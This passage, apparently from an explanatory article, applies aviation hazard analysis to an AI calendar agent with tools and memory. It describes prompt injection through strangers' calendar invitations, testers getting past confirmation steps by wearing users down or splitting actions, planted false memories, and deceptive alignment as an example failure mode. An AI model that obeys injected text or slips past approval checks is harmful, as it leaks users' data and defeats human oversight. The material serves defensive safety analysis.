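# Block-by-block hazard analysis, from avionics to AI agents with tools and memory

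## How aircraft hazard analysis works, and what an AI agent is made of

In hazard analysis, safety engineers look for ways a system could cause harm, ideally before it does. In one of the oldest methods, an engineer draws the system as a diagram of blocks, each a part or function with inputs, outputs and a stated job. The engineer then goes through the blocks one at a time and asks how each could go wrong and how that would affect the whole system. The US armed forces wrote down a procedure like this in 1949. Civil aviation had a version by 1967, and carmakers, food producers and hospitals followed.

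An AI agent can be drawn on the same kind of diagram. An agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop, so that the model can call tools (functions that read or change something outside it) and act on the results. People disagree about whether analyzing an agent block by block finds the harms that matter. Some safety engineers prefer to examine the commands that control a system. *A Comparison of SAE ARP 4761 and STPA Safety Assessment Processes* (Fleming, Thomas and Leveson, 2015) reworks aviation's own textbook example using STPA, a method that looks for commands that would be unsafe in some context even when no part has failed. Security engineers more often follow the data and look hardest at trust boundaries, the lines in a diagram where data passes between parties or components that deserve different degrees of trust.

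### The aviation process

Two documents describe current practice for airliners. SAE International, an engineering standards body, issued the recommended practice ARP4761A in December 2023. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued advisory circular AC 25.1309-1B, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), in August 2024. The circular explains one acceptable way to comply with the safety rule for aircraft systems, which the FAA had amended three days earlier in *System Safety Assessments* (2024). Manufacturers may propose other ways, but the FAA already recognises SAE's methods as valid when applied correctly.

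Aircraft hazard analysis starts with functional hazard assessment (FHA). Engineers list what the aircraft has to do, ask how each function could fail, and rate how severe the result would be. Wasson, Neogi and colleagues (2022), in *Functional Hazard Assessment for the eVTOL Aircraft Supporting Urban Air Mobility (UAM)*, call this "structured brainstorming". In their work for NASA on a hypothetical electric air taxi, they began with four functions (aviate, navigate, communicate, transport), broke those into smaller ones, and asked what would happen if each were absent, late or wrong. They also distinguished the failure of a function, which is an event, from a hazard, which is the state in which that event leaves the aircraft. A hazard leads to a loss, such as deaths or a wrecked aircraft, when outside conditions are bad enough.

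Other organisations use longer lists of prompts. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Functional Safety Analysis*, a guidance page, has analysts consider degraded performance, functions that start when they aren't wanted, human error, and hazards that a function might pose while it performs normally. The last of these is easy to skip because nothing has gone wrong, but it may be the most useful prompt for software agents.

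The FAA sorts the results into five severity classes, and attaches to most of them a limit on how often the failure may occur.

| Class | Typical effect | Limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | None |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew | About 10⁻³ (for reference; the FAA asks for no calculation) |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins, distress and possibly injuries | About 10⁻⁵ |
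| Hazardous | Much smaller margins, a crew too burdened to rely on, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people other than the flight crew | About 10⁻⁷ |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 10⁻⁹ |

The one-in-a-billion figure has a rougher origin than its precision suggests. In the 1960s the British authority responsible for certifying Concorde took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours, and estimated that a tenth of those came from the design of aircraft systems. That gave a budget of 10⁻⁷ per hour for all such causes together. Checking every hazard against a shared budget proved impractical, so the authority assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

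10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹

The FAA has kept the 10⁻⁹ figure because aircraft designed to it have had an acceptable safety record. But a calculated probability that low is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can happen. And with narrow exceptions, no single failure may lead to a catastrophe, however unlikely the manufacturer thinks it is.

The textbook example is an airliner's wheel brakes. Here is one row of the assessment, which the UK Ministry of Defence adapted from SAE's older edition.

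| Function | Failure condition | Phase | Effect | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decelerate aircraft on the ground | Loss of deceleration, with no warning to the crew | Landing or rejected take-off | The crew cannot slow the aircraft, which overruns at high speed | Catastrophic |

The same loss during taxiing rates only as major, with a target of 10⁻⁵, because the aircraft would hit a terminal or a vehicle at low speed. Severity depends on both the failure and the situation, so the analyst has to name the situation. The row also contains nothing about pumps, valves or computers, so an engineer could fill it in before anyone had designed the brakes.

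The rating forces design decisions. SAE's *Contiguous Aircraft/System Development Process Example* follows a braking system for an imaginary airliner through several designs. Bozzano, Cimatti and colleagues later worked with Boeing engineers to rebuild these as formal models in *Formal Design and Safety Analysis of AIR6110 Wheel Brake System*. The first design had one hydraulic circuit and one control unit. One requirement was that loss of all wheel braking on landing be "extremely remote", the term for the 10⁻⁷ limit. That is a class below the row above, presumably because wheel brakes are not an aircraft's only means of slowing down. A safety assessment of the first design led to a second hydraulic circuit and a second control computer. A selector valve now switches to the backup circuit when pressure drops in the main one, and an accumulator holds enough pressure for emergency braking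 if the backup pump fails too.

### Working down, working up, and checking independence

To judge whether a design like this meets its target, engineers use a fault tree. They put the bad outcome at the top and work downwards, identifying at each level which failures, alone or together, would be enough to cause the event above. If an event requires two independent failures, engineers multiply their probabilities. In an example from the FAA, one component has a 5 × 10⁻⁵ chance of failing during a flight of two and a half hours, and another has a 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ chance. The chance that both fail is 1.25 × 10⁻¹⁰ per flight, or 5 × 10⁻¹¹ per flight hour, which is well below the catastrophic limit.

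Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) goes in the opposite direction. It starts with the ways a part can fail, called its failure modes, and works up to the effect on the system. For example, a seal in a brake manifold leaks, the pressure in the main brake hose falls, the left wheel stops braking, and the aircraft slows poorly and drifts to one side. Each such chain takes up a row in a worksheet, and these rows often supply the bottom level of the fault tree.

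The parts in the worksheet can be physical pieces or functions. The FAA concedes that nobody can carry out an exhaustive piece-by-piece FMEA on modern microcircuits, and that analysts of such equipment may have to work with functions instead. This loses some certainty, but analysts can compensate with pessimistic assumptions, for instance that every failure mode of a block leads to the outcome under study. Both kinds of FMEA can also miss obscure failure modes, because analysts working upward typically list only the dominant ones, such as "loss of command signal". The FAA's example of an obscure one is an intermittent short circuit in the path of a monitored signal, which defeats the monitor meant to catch it.

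All the multiplication above assumes that the blocks fail independently, and common cause analysis checks that assumption. A common cause is one condition that makes several blocks that were assumed to be independent fail together. Suppose that a fault in a shared power supply disables both components in the fault-tree example once in a million flights. The chance of losing both is then at least 10⁻⁶ per flight, some 8,000 times the figure that multiplication gave. Aviation engineers look for common causes in separate studies of equipment that sits close together, of outside events such as bird strikes and burst tyres, and of mistakes in design, manufacture or maintenance shared by duplicated parts. In the brake system, they would examine the selector valve closely because it serves both hydraulic circuits. The FAA counts any set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can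 show that they are independent, so the ban on single failures that lead to catastrophe applies to them.

Asking "what can this block do wrong?" is closer to doing an FMEA on a functional block diagram, with severity ratings taken from an FHA, than to doing an FHA. People who borrow the idea from aviation often call it FHA anyway. The guidance in the standards fits this classification. Mbaye, Hulse and colleagues found in *Towards Computational Functional Hazard Assessment (CFHA)* that ARP4761A prescribes the columns of the FHA table and supplies examples, but offers very little help with identifying functions or handling interactions between them. They found much more detail on drawing a function block diagram in SAE 926, which descends from early FMEA standards.

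FHA establishes which outcomes matter and how serious each one is, and going through the blocks then shows where they could start. Someone who goes straight to the blocks may fill in a long worksheet without deciding what would count as serious. Mbaye and colleagues warn that after a poor FHA, even rigorous testing can leave an aircraft unsafe, because the engineers will have tested against the wrong requirements.

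The FAA also wants analysts to examine each function alongside the others, because failures that rate as minor or major individually may be hazardous or catastrophic in combination. It distinguishes errors, such as a mistake in a requirement or a line of code, from the failures they may cause. For complex systems, the FAA accepts development assurance, meaning disciplined control over how engineers specify, build and check a product, as a way to limit such errors. This approach is somewhat harder to apply to a language model.

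### What happens inside an agent

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. It cannot open a calendar. What makes it an agent is the loop program, a piece of ordinary software that goes through the same cycle again and again:

1. The program assembles the context, which is all the text that the model gets at one step: standing instructions from the developer, the user's request, descriptions of the available tools, and whatever has accumulated since.
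2. It sends the context to the model, which returns either a reply for the user or a request to call a tool with certain inputs.
3. If the model has requested a tool, the program runs it, sometimes after asking the user for permission.
4. The program adds the tool's result to the context and goes back to the second step.

The cycle ends when the model returns a reply instead of a tool request. The third step matters for a hazard analysis because the model only proposes an action and the program carries it out, so a check can be placed between the two.

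In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) illustrate the risks of tool use with a calendar agent, which is the example used from here on. It is meant to resolve scheduling conflicts whenever the user edits the calendar. It has three tools: `list_events` returns all events with their details, `update_event` changes the details of an event, and `send_email` sends a message to an address. Doshi and colleagues deliberately chose a narrow agent, arguing that it is hard to state precise safety requirements for an agent that might do anything.

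The scenario involves no attacker. A user adds an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, which clashes with a work meeting with Bob. The agent asks whether to move the meeting, the user agrees, and the agent emails the affected colleagues about the change, revealing the medical appointment. In hazard analysis, the loss is the disclosure of medical information to colleagues. The hazard is the state just before the loss, when a message about to be sent contains private details.

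Many agents also have a memory store, which holds text or data that the agent saves in one session and reads in a later one. The agent that Doshi and colleagues describe has no memory store, but the version analysed from here on adds one. It could record that Bob prefers afternoon meetings, for example, and use the note next month. With this addition, a fault can remain in the store unnoticed between sessions, much like what aviation engineers call a latent failure.

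In another block, the confirmation step, the program pauses and asks the user to approve an action. This safeguard is common, but Doshi and colleagues doubt that it works at scale, because people who see too many requests get used to them and stop paying attention. Their scenario suggests a further problem: the user answered sensibly, but was asked about the time of the meeting and not the wording of the email. Aviation has faced a similar problem with pilots. Before a manufacturer may rely on the crew to correct a failure, the FAA expects it to verify that the system gives the warning, that the crew will recognise it, and that they can reasonably be expected to act in time. The FAA does not ask for a probability of crew error, because it considers such figures infeasible at present.

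### The eight blocks

Put together, the extended calendar agent looks like this:

```
user <---> confirmation step <---> loop program <---> model
  |                                   ^     |
  +--- requests and calendar edits ---+     |


|
        +---------------+---------------+---+-----------+
        |               |               |               |
   list_events    update_event     send_email     memory store
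        |               |               |
        +-------+-------+               v
                |                   attendees
        calendar service <--- invitations from outsiders
```

The user, the attendees and the outsiders are people, and stand outside the system. That leaves eight blocks.

| Block | Stated job |
|---|---|
| Loop program | Assemble the context, pass it to the model, run the tools that the model requests, and add their results to the context |
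| Model | Given the context, produce the tool request or reply that best serves the user's request |
| `list_events` | Return all events with their details |
| `update_event` | Change the named event as requested, and no other |
| `send_email` | Deliver the given text to the given address |
| Calendar service | Store events, accept invitations, and return both unaltered |
| Memory store | Keep what the agent saves and return it in later sessions |
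| Confirmation step | Show the user a proposed action and pass on the answer |

The list omits the context because the context flows between the blocks and is not a block itself. Every later decision the model makes depends on it, so it is an obvious place to look for common causes.

From here on, a failure means that a block departs from its stated job. The FAA similarly considers a component to have failed when it "no longer functions as intended", whether it does nothing or does the wrong thing. A written job makes the term easier to apply to an agent, where intentions are often vague, but whether something counts as a failure then depends on how the job is worded. In the medical scenario, `send_email` did not fail, because it delivered the text it received to the address it received. The model is harder to judge. The table gives its job as serving the user's request and does not mention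 privacy, so one analyst might record a failure and another might not. An analyst could add privacy to the job description, but would have to think of it first.

The arrow at the bottom right of the diagram deserves the most suspicion. Calendar services commonly accept invitations from outside the organisation, and the sender can write anything in the title and description. When `list_events` returns the day's events, the loop program copies that text into the context. The model receives instructions and data in one stream, with no reliable barrier between them.

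This allows prompt injection, in which someone places text in material the agent will read and the model treats that text as an instruction. For example, an invitation's description might include an instruction to email the week's schedule to a certain address. Doshi and colleagues cite a real case on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Injected instructions caused an agent to read files from a private repository and post their contents publicly.

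By these job descriptions, a model that obeys instructions in a stranger's calendar invitation has failed, because it no longer serves the user. The calendar service and `list_events` have not failed, although both passed along the harmful text. Aviation offers little guidance on such attacks. The FAA's safety analysis covers outside events such as lightning, ice and birds, but its definition of an external event excludes sabotage and other intentional acts, and the industry has separate standards for airworthiness security. Safety and security are difficult to separate for an agent, because malicious and ordinary invitations arrive by the same route, in the same format, and pass through the same blocks.

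## The case for examining every block

People who look for hazards in an AI agent tend to start with the language model, because it is the new and unpredictable part. The main argument for examining every block is that it makes analysts consider the dull parts too, which often break. For example, someone who has to fill in five rows about `update_event` will think about how it could fail.

The work can also be divided among people. The programmer who maintains the email code can fill in the rows for `send_email` without knowing anything about language models, while a colleague takes the memory store. Other people can check the finished worksheet and see which rows to reopen when the agent changes, which happens often. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) advise developers to document every change to a prompt, model, tool or workflow and to retest whatever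 it affects, since evidence about the old configuration may no longer hold.

The analyst also doesn't need a theory of how the model works. Nobody can fully explain why a language model produces a particular output, but an analyst can still list a request for the wrong tool as a possible failure and work out its effects. Aviation analysts handle complicated microcircuits in much the same way.

### Forty rows for a calendar agent

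As in aviation, the analysis should start with losses and their severity. Three losses cover most of what could go badly wrong with the calendar agent: someone learns private information, someone misses an appointment, or an outsider takes control of its actions.

The worksheet below rates severity in four classes from MIL-STD-882E, a US military safety standard that Boston, Hanson and colleagues adapted for AI agents in *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026). For this agent, "catastrophic" means that an outsider is directing it and someone has to shut it down at once. "Critical" means that private or unapproved text has reached people and nobody can recall it. "Marginal" covers correctable harm, such as a meeting at the wrong time, and "negligible" covers nuisances. These boundaries are judgements, as are most published ones. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), for example,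 rates agent failures by the scope of the harm, whether it was reversible, how much autonomy the agent had and whether anyone could detect the problem in time, but describes its ratings as illustrative and not empirically validated.

For each block, the analyst then considers five ways in which it could depart from its stated job:

- no output
- unrequested output
- wrong output
- output at the wrong time or in the wrong order
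- output to the wrong recipient

The first four prompts resemble those that analysts use for aircraft functions. The fifth matters more for software that handles private data, where correct information can do harm if it reaches the wrong person. Eight blocks and five prompts make 40 rows, which one person could fill in within a working day at ten minutes a row.

NASA's *Intro to Hazard Analysis with the Functional Reasoning Design Language (FRDL)* sets out a simple way to work through a row. The analyst imagines the system working normally, puts the fault into one block, and works out what changes in the flows out of it. The analyst then does the same for each block that receives a changed flow, until there are no further effects. To look for causes, the analyst follows the same path backwards.

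Suppose `list_events` returns times without a time zone. The loop program copies them into the context, where a morning meeting now seems to be in the afternoon. The model finds a clash that doesn't exist and proposes moving the meeting with Bob. The user approves without looking at the calendar. Although every block after `list_events` does its job, `update_event` moves a meeting that didn't need to move, and `send_email` notifies Bob of the change.

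Here are ten of the 40 rows, with at least one for each block.

| Block and prompt | Failure | Local effect | Effect on the system | Severity | Detection | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop program: no output | Drops an error message from `update_event` | The context has no sign that the edit failed | The agent tells colleagues about a move that never happened | Marginal | Read the event again after each edit | Stop the run when a tool returns nothing |
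| Loop program: wrong order | Runs `send_email` before the user has answered | The email leaves without approval | Colleagues read a message that nobody checked | Critical | Compare the times of approvals and tool calls in the log | Make `send_email` reject any call without proof of approval |
| Model: wrong output | Explains the move by naming the medical appointment | `send_email` receives private text | Colleagues learn about the treatment | Critical | Search outgoing text for details of other events | Give the model only the times of private events |
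| Model: unrequested output | Follows an instruction in a stranger's invitation | The loop program receives a request to email out the week's schedule | An outsider gets the schedule and can direct the agent again | Catastrophic | Flag recipients outside the organisation | Block outside addresses unless the user typed them |
| `list_events`: wrong output | Returns times without a time zone | The context shows events at the wrong hours | The agent moves a meeting to resolve a clash that doesn't exist | Marginal | Check a known test event at start-up | Reject any time that lacks a zone |
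| `update_event`: wrong recipient | Changes a weekly series instead of one meeting | Every later meeting moves too | People miss meetings for weeks | Marginal | Count the events changed and compare with the approval | Require the identifier of a single event, and keep a copy for undoing |
| `send_email`: wrong recipient | Copies in everyone on an earlier thread | The message reaches people whom the model didn't name | Any private details spread further | Critical | Compare requested with actual recipients | Start a new message every time |
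| Calendar service: unrequested output | Sends its own notice whenever an event changes | Attendees get two messages | Colleagues see whatever the model wrote in the event's description | Negligible, or critical if the description has private details | Change a test event and see who hears about it | Turn off automatic notices |
| Memory store: wrong output | Returns Bob's old preference after he has changed it | An outdated note enters the context | The agent keeps proposing times that Bob can't make | Marginal | Show the user all notes with their dates | Replace the old note when saving a new one on the same subject |
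| Confirmation step: wrong output | Shows the move but leaves out the email | The user approves without seeing the text | The email goes out unchecked, whatever it contains | Critical | Compare what the user saw with the tool calls that ran | Build the question from the tool calls, including the full text of any email |

Only two of these rows concern the model. A group brainstorming about AI risk would probably think of both, but might well miss the weekly series or the reply to an old thread. Some combinations that sound meaningless at first turn out to be useful. For example, `list_events` could have a wrong recipient if the loop program serves several people and a badly designed cache returns one person's events in another person's session.

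The medical email appears twice in the worksheet. An analyst who left privacy out when describing the model's job could still find the problem at the confirmation step, by asking what an email nobody had seen might contain. This overlap makes the worksheet repetitive, but it gives people a second chance to find what they missed.

It helps to read down the columns as well as across the rows. A log that compares what the user approved with what the tools did would help detect four of the ten failures: the early email, the moved series, the extra recipients and the incomplete confirmation. Someone who reads only across the rows may add four separate fixes instead. Each safeguard is also a new block that can fail, so it needs five rows of its own. A filter for outside addresses could block a legitimate client, or stop working after an update without anyone noticing.

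### Evidence that ordinary parts fail

*Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (Shah, Morovati and colleagues, 2026) examines what goes wrong in agent software. The researchers collected closed issues (problem reports that developers have dealt with) and merged pull requests (code changes that they have accepted) from 40 popular Python projects on GitHub. Filtering, partly with a language model, left 13,602 items. The researchers then drew a random sample of 385 faults, balanced by type of project, and classified them by hand into 34 types.

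Many of the faults they found were ordinary software problems. The largest group, with 155 faults, concerned infrastructure, including 72 problems with installing software or keeping its versions compatible and 47 in which programs handled errors badly. Another 59 faults arose when a program misread its input. Only eight faults were in the memory code and 11 in tool calls. Even the 48 faults at the interface with the language model were mostly problems such as outdated request formats, wrong settings and miscounted text lengths.

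The root causes were similarly mundane. Shah and colleagues tabulated causes for 361 faults, and two causes made up about half the total. Data schema mismatches, in which one part produces data in a form that another doesn't expect, accounted for 28.0%. Dependency drift, in which a change to an outside library breaks the software that relies on it, accounted for 21.9%.

Many individual cases could be entered in the calendar agent's worksheet. In the agent-building program Langflow, a wrong setting made a process run several times and repeat its tool calls, which for the calendar agent could mean sending Bob the same email twice. MindsDB, a system that connects AI models to databases, hid errors when a deletion failed. CAMEL, a framework for building agents, mishandled timestamps when it wrote to memory. Shah and colleagues surveyed 145 developers, who rated the practical relevance of the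 fault types at 3.97 out of 5 on average.

The 385 faults are good evidence that parts fail, but much weaker evidence about harm. A failed installation stops an agent from running at all, and an agent that isn't running can do little harm. Only 37 of the faults came from finished applications, while 234 came from frameworks that developers use to build agents.

A sample of repaired bugs will rarely include harm that happened when nothing was broken. The researchers kept only issues with some sign of resolution, and tried to remove feature requests and user mistakes. If somebody had reported the medical email, a developer might have replied that the software was working as designed, or treated the report as a request for a privacy feature. Either way, the report would probably have been left out of the sample. One developer in the survey complained that many failures were "cases where the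 LLM output looks correct but is logically wrong".

Boston and colleagues found another reason to begin with the routine parts. They tested an early-stage agent system for auditors that searches documents for liabilities a company has failed to record. They ran it 220 times on 120 synthetic document bundles, some with planted errors. Their monitors couldn't distinguish the runs with planted errors from the clean ones. Defects in how the system's stages fitted together masked the difference, and one monitor detected the same integration gap in every run.

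The researchers also sorted the findings by severity class, passing 243 critical ones to people and leaving 10,210 marginal ones to automatic tracking. They knew beforehand that the system had integration defects, so the study can't establish how common such defects are. But a team looking for subtle model errors may be unable to see them until it has fixed the connections around the model.

### Published lists as a source of rows

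Even experts find it very difficult and slow to list a sufficiently complete set of hazards from a blank page, according to *Hazard Analysis for RAG-LLM Systems* (Charnetzki and Pomales, 2025), which draws on work at MITRE, a US non-profit that does research for the government. Charnetzki and Pomales were using STPA, but filling in an empty worksheet of failure modes is difficult in much the same way. They also found that long lists quickly become overwhelming and repetitive, and settled on six general scenarios that analysts could adapt to a particular system.

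In April 2025, Microsoft published a longer list, *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*, in which Bryan, Severi and colleagues describe 27 failure modes. They found these through what they call a failure mode and effects analysis of current and future agents. Their team attacked working systems, reviewed code, and interviewed people outside Microsoft who build agents. They classed ten as new to agents and 17 as known from other AI systems but more serious in agents. Microsoft recommends using the list during design, alongside the threat modelling that security teams already do.

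Each entry has a description and a sample scenario, so an analyst can turn it into a worksheet row fairly easily. The six new security failures, such as a malicious agent impersonating another, occur mainly in systems with several agents, so an analyst studying the calendar agent could cross them out and note why. Others fit the agent well, including excessive permissions, attempts to bypass the confirmation step, and planted false memories, an attack Microsoft tested on an email assistant.

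One entry in the list describes a harm that the five prompts would probably not suggest. An agent manages the calendars of people around the world, and nobody has told it whose convenience comes first. It favours users in the United States, so their colleagues elsewhere get worse working hours. The harm appears only in the pattern of invitations, because no single invitation is wrong. An analyst who knows the list might add a row for this harm under the model and propose to detect it by regularly comparing meeting times across offices.

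Microsoft revised its taxonomy of agent failures after a year of staged attacks on deployed agents. *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) describes the first version as largely forward-looking, and reports that experience confirmed some of its predictions and falsified others. Microsoft's testers bypassed the confirmation step more consistently than they exploited any other weakness. They wore users down with repeated requests, or split an action into steps that each looked too minor to need review. Microsoft now advises developers to base approval requests on the underlying tool calls rather than on the agent's description of them. The last row of the worksheet lists this safeguard.

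The update adds seven failure modes. Five of them could affect the calendar agent:

- A compromised outside component, such as a tool description with hidden instructions, changes how the agent behaves.
- An attacker redirects the agent's goal with instructions that look like part of the task.
- Material from early in a session biases later steps.
- An attacker abuses the protocol that connects the model to its tools.
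- The agent reveals details of its own design that help an attacker.

The third is hard to analyze block by block, because Microsoft found that neither the early material nor any later step has to look abnormal on its own. An analyst can record it in the model's row, but detecting it requires looking at the whole session.

Microsoft calls its list "a threat modeling tool, not a compliance checklist". It suggests asking, for each category, whether it can occur in the system, under what conditions, and whether any control would detect or prevent it. Other lists are useful in the same way. *AgentDoG* (2026), for example, includes an agent's failure to check what its tools return, which is what happened with the missing time zones. But an analyst who only copies from lists gives up the main advantage of the procedure, because the lists are unlikely to include details such as this particular calendar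 treating a weekly series as one event.

### Which diagram, and how much detail

Two competent analysts may draw different diagrams of the same agent and so end up with different rows. Aviation has this problem too, because its standards give little guidance on modelling a system. Hulse, Mbaye and Irshad point out in *Defining a Modelling Language to Support Functional Hazard Assessment* (2024) that some analysts draw flow charts, while others draw hierarchies of functions or diagrams of control. An arrow may mean that one step follows another, that data passes between two blocks, or that one thing causes another.

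The calendar diagram has no arrow from the calendar service to the attendees, although the service may send them automatic notices. In this case the worksheet exposed the mistake, because anyone considering unrequested output from the service would notice that the diagram didn't show where it went. NASA expects analysts to find such gaps, and tells them to update the diagram when it lacks a flow they need.

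A missing block is harder to notice, since nobody fills in rows for it. The eight-block diagram has no box for the outside libraries on which the loop program and the tools depend, but dependency drift caused more than a fifth of the faults for which Shah and colleagues tabulated a cause. An analyst who notices the omission can fix it by adding a block for the libraries or by treating an update as a common cause that might affect several blocks at once.

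Hulse and colleagues at NASA have tried to reduce the ambiguity with the Functional Reasoning Design Language, or FRDL. In FRDL, whatever passes between blocks has its own symbol, called a flow, which several blocks can share. Separate arrows show how a change in a block affects a flow and vice versa. Analysts can also tag a block to record, for instance, whether it is a person or a physical process, and when it operates.

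The researchers demonstrated FRDL on a drone that surveys wildfires and drops retardant. On a conventional flow chart, they could readily see only that a motor failure would keep the drone from reaching the fire and dropping its load. On the FRDL diagram, they could also see that it could cause abnormal energy use, because the motor shares a power supply with other functions. Faults can travel against the arrows of an ordinary diagram. Hulse and colleagues note that a short circuit in a light bulb puts out the light and also affects the supply that feeds the bulb.

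This approach suits AI agents fairly well. The context, which has no block of its own, would appear in FRDL as a flow shared by everything that reads or writes it. An analyst could then see that if `list_events` returned thousands of events, the loop program might cut the context to fit the model's limit and lose the user's original request.

FRDL takes more effort to set up, and Hulse and colleagues have not yet tested whether engineers who use it find more hazards. The analyst still has to decide how to represent the system, what to assume about how faults spread, and when to stop the analysis. A shared language makes it easier for two people to see where their diagrams differ, but it doesn't establish which diagram is right.

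They also have to agree on how finely to divide the system. In *MemFail*, Garg, Song and Kolhe (2026) split agent memory into summarising, storing and retrieving. They argue that tests which treat memory as a single box can't show which operation caused a wrong answer, and they built five datasets that each target one operation. In the calendar agent, the outdated note about Bob could come from any of the three. The summary might have dropped the words "until June", the store might have failed to replace the old note, or the search might have picked the older of two notes. Each fault would need a different fix, which is a good reason to split the block. The split would bring the total to ten blocks and 50 rows.

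At the other extreme, *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) gives an example FMEA entry whose component is an AI system's entire "alignment mechanism", such as training on human feedback. The failure mode is that the system becomes deceptively aligned, meaning it appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing others. The effect is harmful actions that cause economic or physical damage. An entry this broad gives the maintainer of a calendar agent little to act on, though the danger may be real. A sensible rule is to keep splitting a block until its parts would no longer need different safeguards.

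*ARGOS* (2026), which concerns robots that follow spoken or written instructions, raises a more basic objection. Automated hazard analysis usually starts from a fixed list of functions such as "navigate" and "lift", but users can ask these robots to do almost anything. The calendar agent largely avoids this problem because its three tools can be misused in only so many ways, but an agent that can write and run any program does not. "Run the given code" is a clear function, but asking how that block could produce the wrong output reveals almost nothing about what the code might do.

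### Examining the arrows

Chemical engineers have long examined connections as well as equipment. In a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, a team goes through a plant's drawing pipe by pipe and applies guide words to the intended flow in each. "More" might lead the team to consider too much pressure, and "reverse" a liquid running backwards. *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) includes HAZOP and FMEA among the methods that developers of language-model systems could borrow.

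Guide words work on data too. Here they are applied to the arrow that carries events from `list_events` back to the loop program.

| Guide word | What it could mean here |
|---|---|
| No | An empty list on a busy day |
| More | Full details of every event, when the agent needed only the times |
| Less | The first page of results without the rest |
| As well as | The day's events plus an instruction that a stranger typed into an invitation |
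| Part of | Times without time zones |
| Reverse | A request to read the calendar that also changes it, for example by accepting invitations |
| Other than | Another user's events |
| Late | A list from before the user's last edit |

Two of these reveal problems that the rows for `list_events` would miss. The tool's stated job is to return all events with their details, so it hasn't failed when it returns the title of a medical appointment. "More" still reveals the problem because it concerns what the agent needs, not what the tool is meant to return. "As well as" reveals the risk of prompt injection in the same way. But the diagram has 12 connections, even counting each two-way connection only once, so eight guide words would add 96 rows to the worksheet's original 40.

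Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, concentrate on the arrows between people and machines. Their method, published in December 2025, has five steps:

1. Draw an activity diagram, which shows who does what and in what order, with a separate lane for each person or system.
2. Mark every point at which something passes between a person and the machine.
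3. Apply a general list of failure modes to each of those points.
4. Rewrite the relevant ones for the particular system.
5. Trace each failure back to its causes and forward to its effects.

The list in the third step covers both the machine and the person who receives its output. For the machine, the analyst considers, among other things, whether the output is accurate, whether it varies when the input stays the same, and whether a small change in input produces a large change in output. For the person, the analyst considers whether they use the output as the designer intended, misuse it, abuse it or ignore it.

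Larwood and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary airport, where an AI system recommends a landing order to air traffic controllers. An aircraft asks to make an unplanned landing. The recommended order might keep changing, or the controller might be unable to understand it in time. Tracing forward, they found that a controller may start to ignore the system altogether after several bad experiences, or may instead accept a recommendation without understanding it. Tracing backward, they found two possible causes, unusual input data and a system that overreacts to small changes.

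Both human reactions are relevant to the calendar agent's confirmation step. A worksheet on that block covers whether it displays the right question and passes on the answer. An analyst who examines the arrow to the user also has to consider whether the user reads the question. But Larwood and colleagues don't offer a fixed procedure for the tracing step, and they present their airport as an illustration, not a test of the method.

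Arrows also help when each part looks fine. Pan and colleagues describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure. The language model presents it as current and a technician accepts it, which leads to a wrong action even though no component appears to have failed in isolation. Asking what else could travel along the arrow from the document store, including an old version, would quickly reveal this hazard. Pan and colleagues propose an "AI-FMEA" that includes such cases and covers failures at four levels: technical components, the agent's working loop, its conduct, and the network of agents and people around it. An analyst using it would examine the technician's acceptance of the procedure as well as the database.

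### Worksheets filled in by language models

A language model could draft the 96 extra rows. Diwakaruni and Krishnamurthy tried this with diagrams of several automotive systems in *AI Powered Failure Mode and Effect Analysis in Safety Critical Industry* (SAE International, April 2026). Their general-purpose models read each diagram, identified the components and signals, and produced a complete FMEA form. Compared with answers validated by experts, the models were 92% accurate at extracting signals and classifying components, and 70–90% accurate at scoring severity, likelihood and ease of detection.

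The first of those figures could still mean gaps in the analysis. If a model misread 8% of the 12 connections in the calendar diagram, it would get about one wrong, and if it missed an arrow entirely, the analysis would lose eight guide-word rows. The rate could be quite different for agents, which are not cars, and for the stronger models that have appeared since. Diwakaruni and Krishnamurthy also found that badly drawn diagrams markedly reduced accuracy, and that the models couldn't reliably come up with new ways to detect failures.

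*AI-driven FMEA* reports that language models made the analysis faster, more accurate and more reliable than traditional methods. *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025), a review of the field, also finds that the models speed up the writing and suggest failures that people hadn't considered, but that they score severity, occurrence and detection inconsistently.

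How people use the model seems to matter a good deal. *From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to reliable hazard identification*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS, compares asking a model for hazards with a more structured process, in which the model first drafts a description of the system and its requirements, and an engineer reviews them before the model proposes any hazards. The model also looks up relevant safety knowledge as it works. On a limited example from collaborative manufacturing, this process produced a better and more orderly set of hazards than an off-the-shelf model, and took less expert effort than a traditional workshop. The set was still less complete than what experts found working alone, though the researchers give no figures for the gap.

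For the calendar agent, a model could reasonably draft the 40 rows and the 96 that follow from the arrows. The engineers should check the diagram before the model starts, and do most of the work on the detection column themselves. Ideally, they would use a different model from the one that runs the agent, because a model that doesn't classify mentioning a medical appointment to colleagues as a hazard could write such an email and then leave the hazard out of the worksheet.

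## The case for examining control instead of parts

Each row of the block worksheet begins with a block that departs from its stated job. Nancy Leveson, the MIT engineer behind STPA, and her colleague John Thomas object that software-heavy systems often cause losses while every part does its job. Their handbook for newcomers to the method (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a day when car ferries in Washington State came to a standstill because rental cars wouldn't drive off them. The cars, the ferries and the rental company's anti-theft device all worked, but the device disabled any car that moved with its engine off, as cars do on a ferry.

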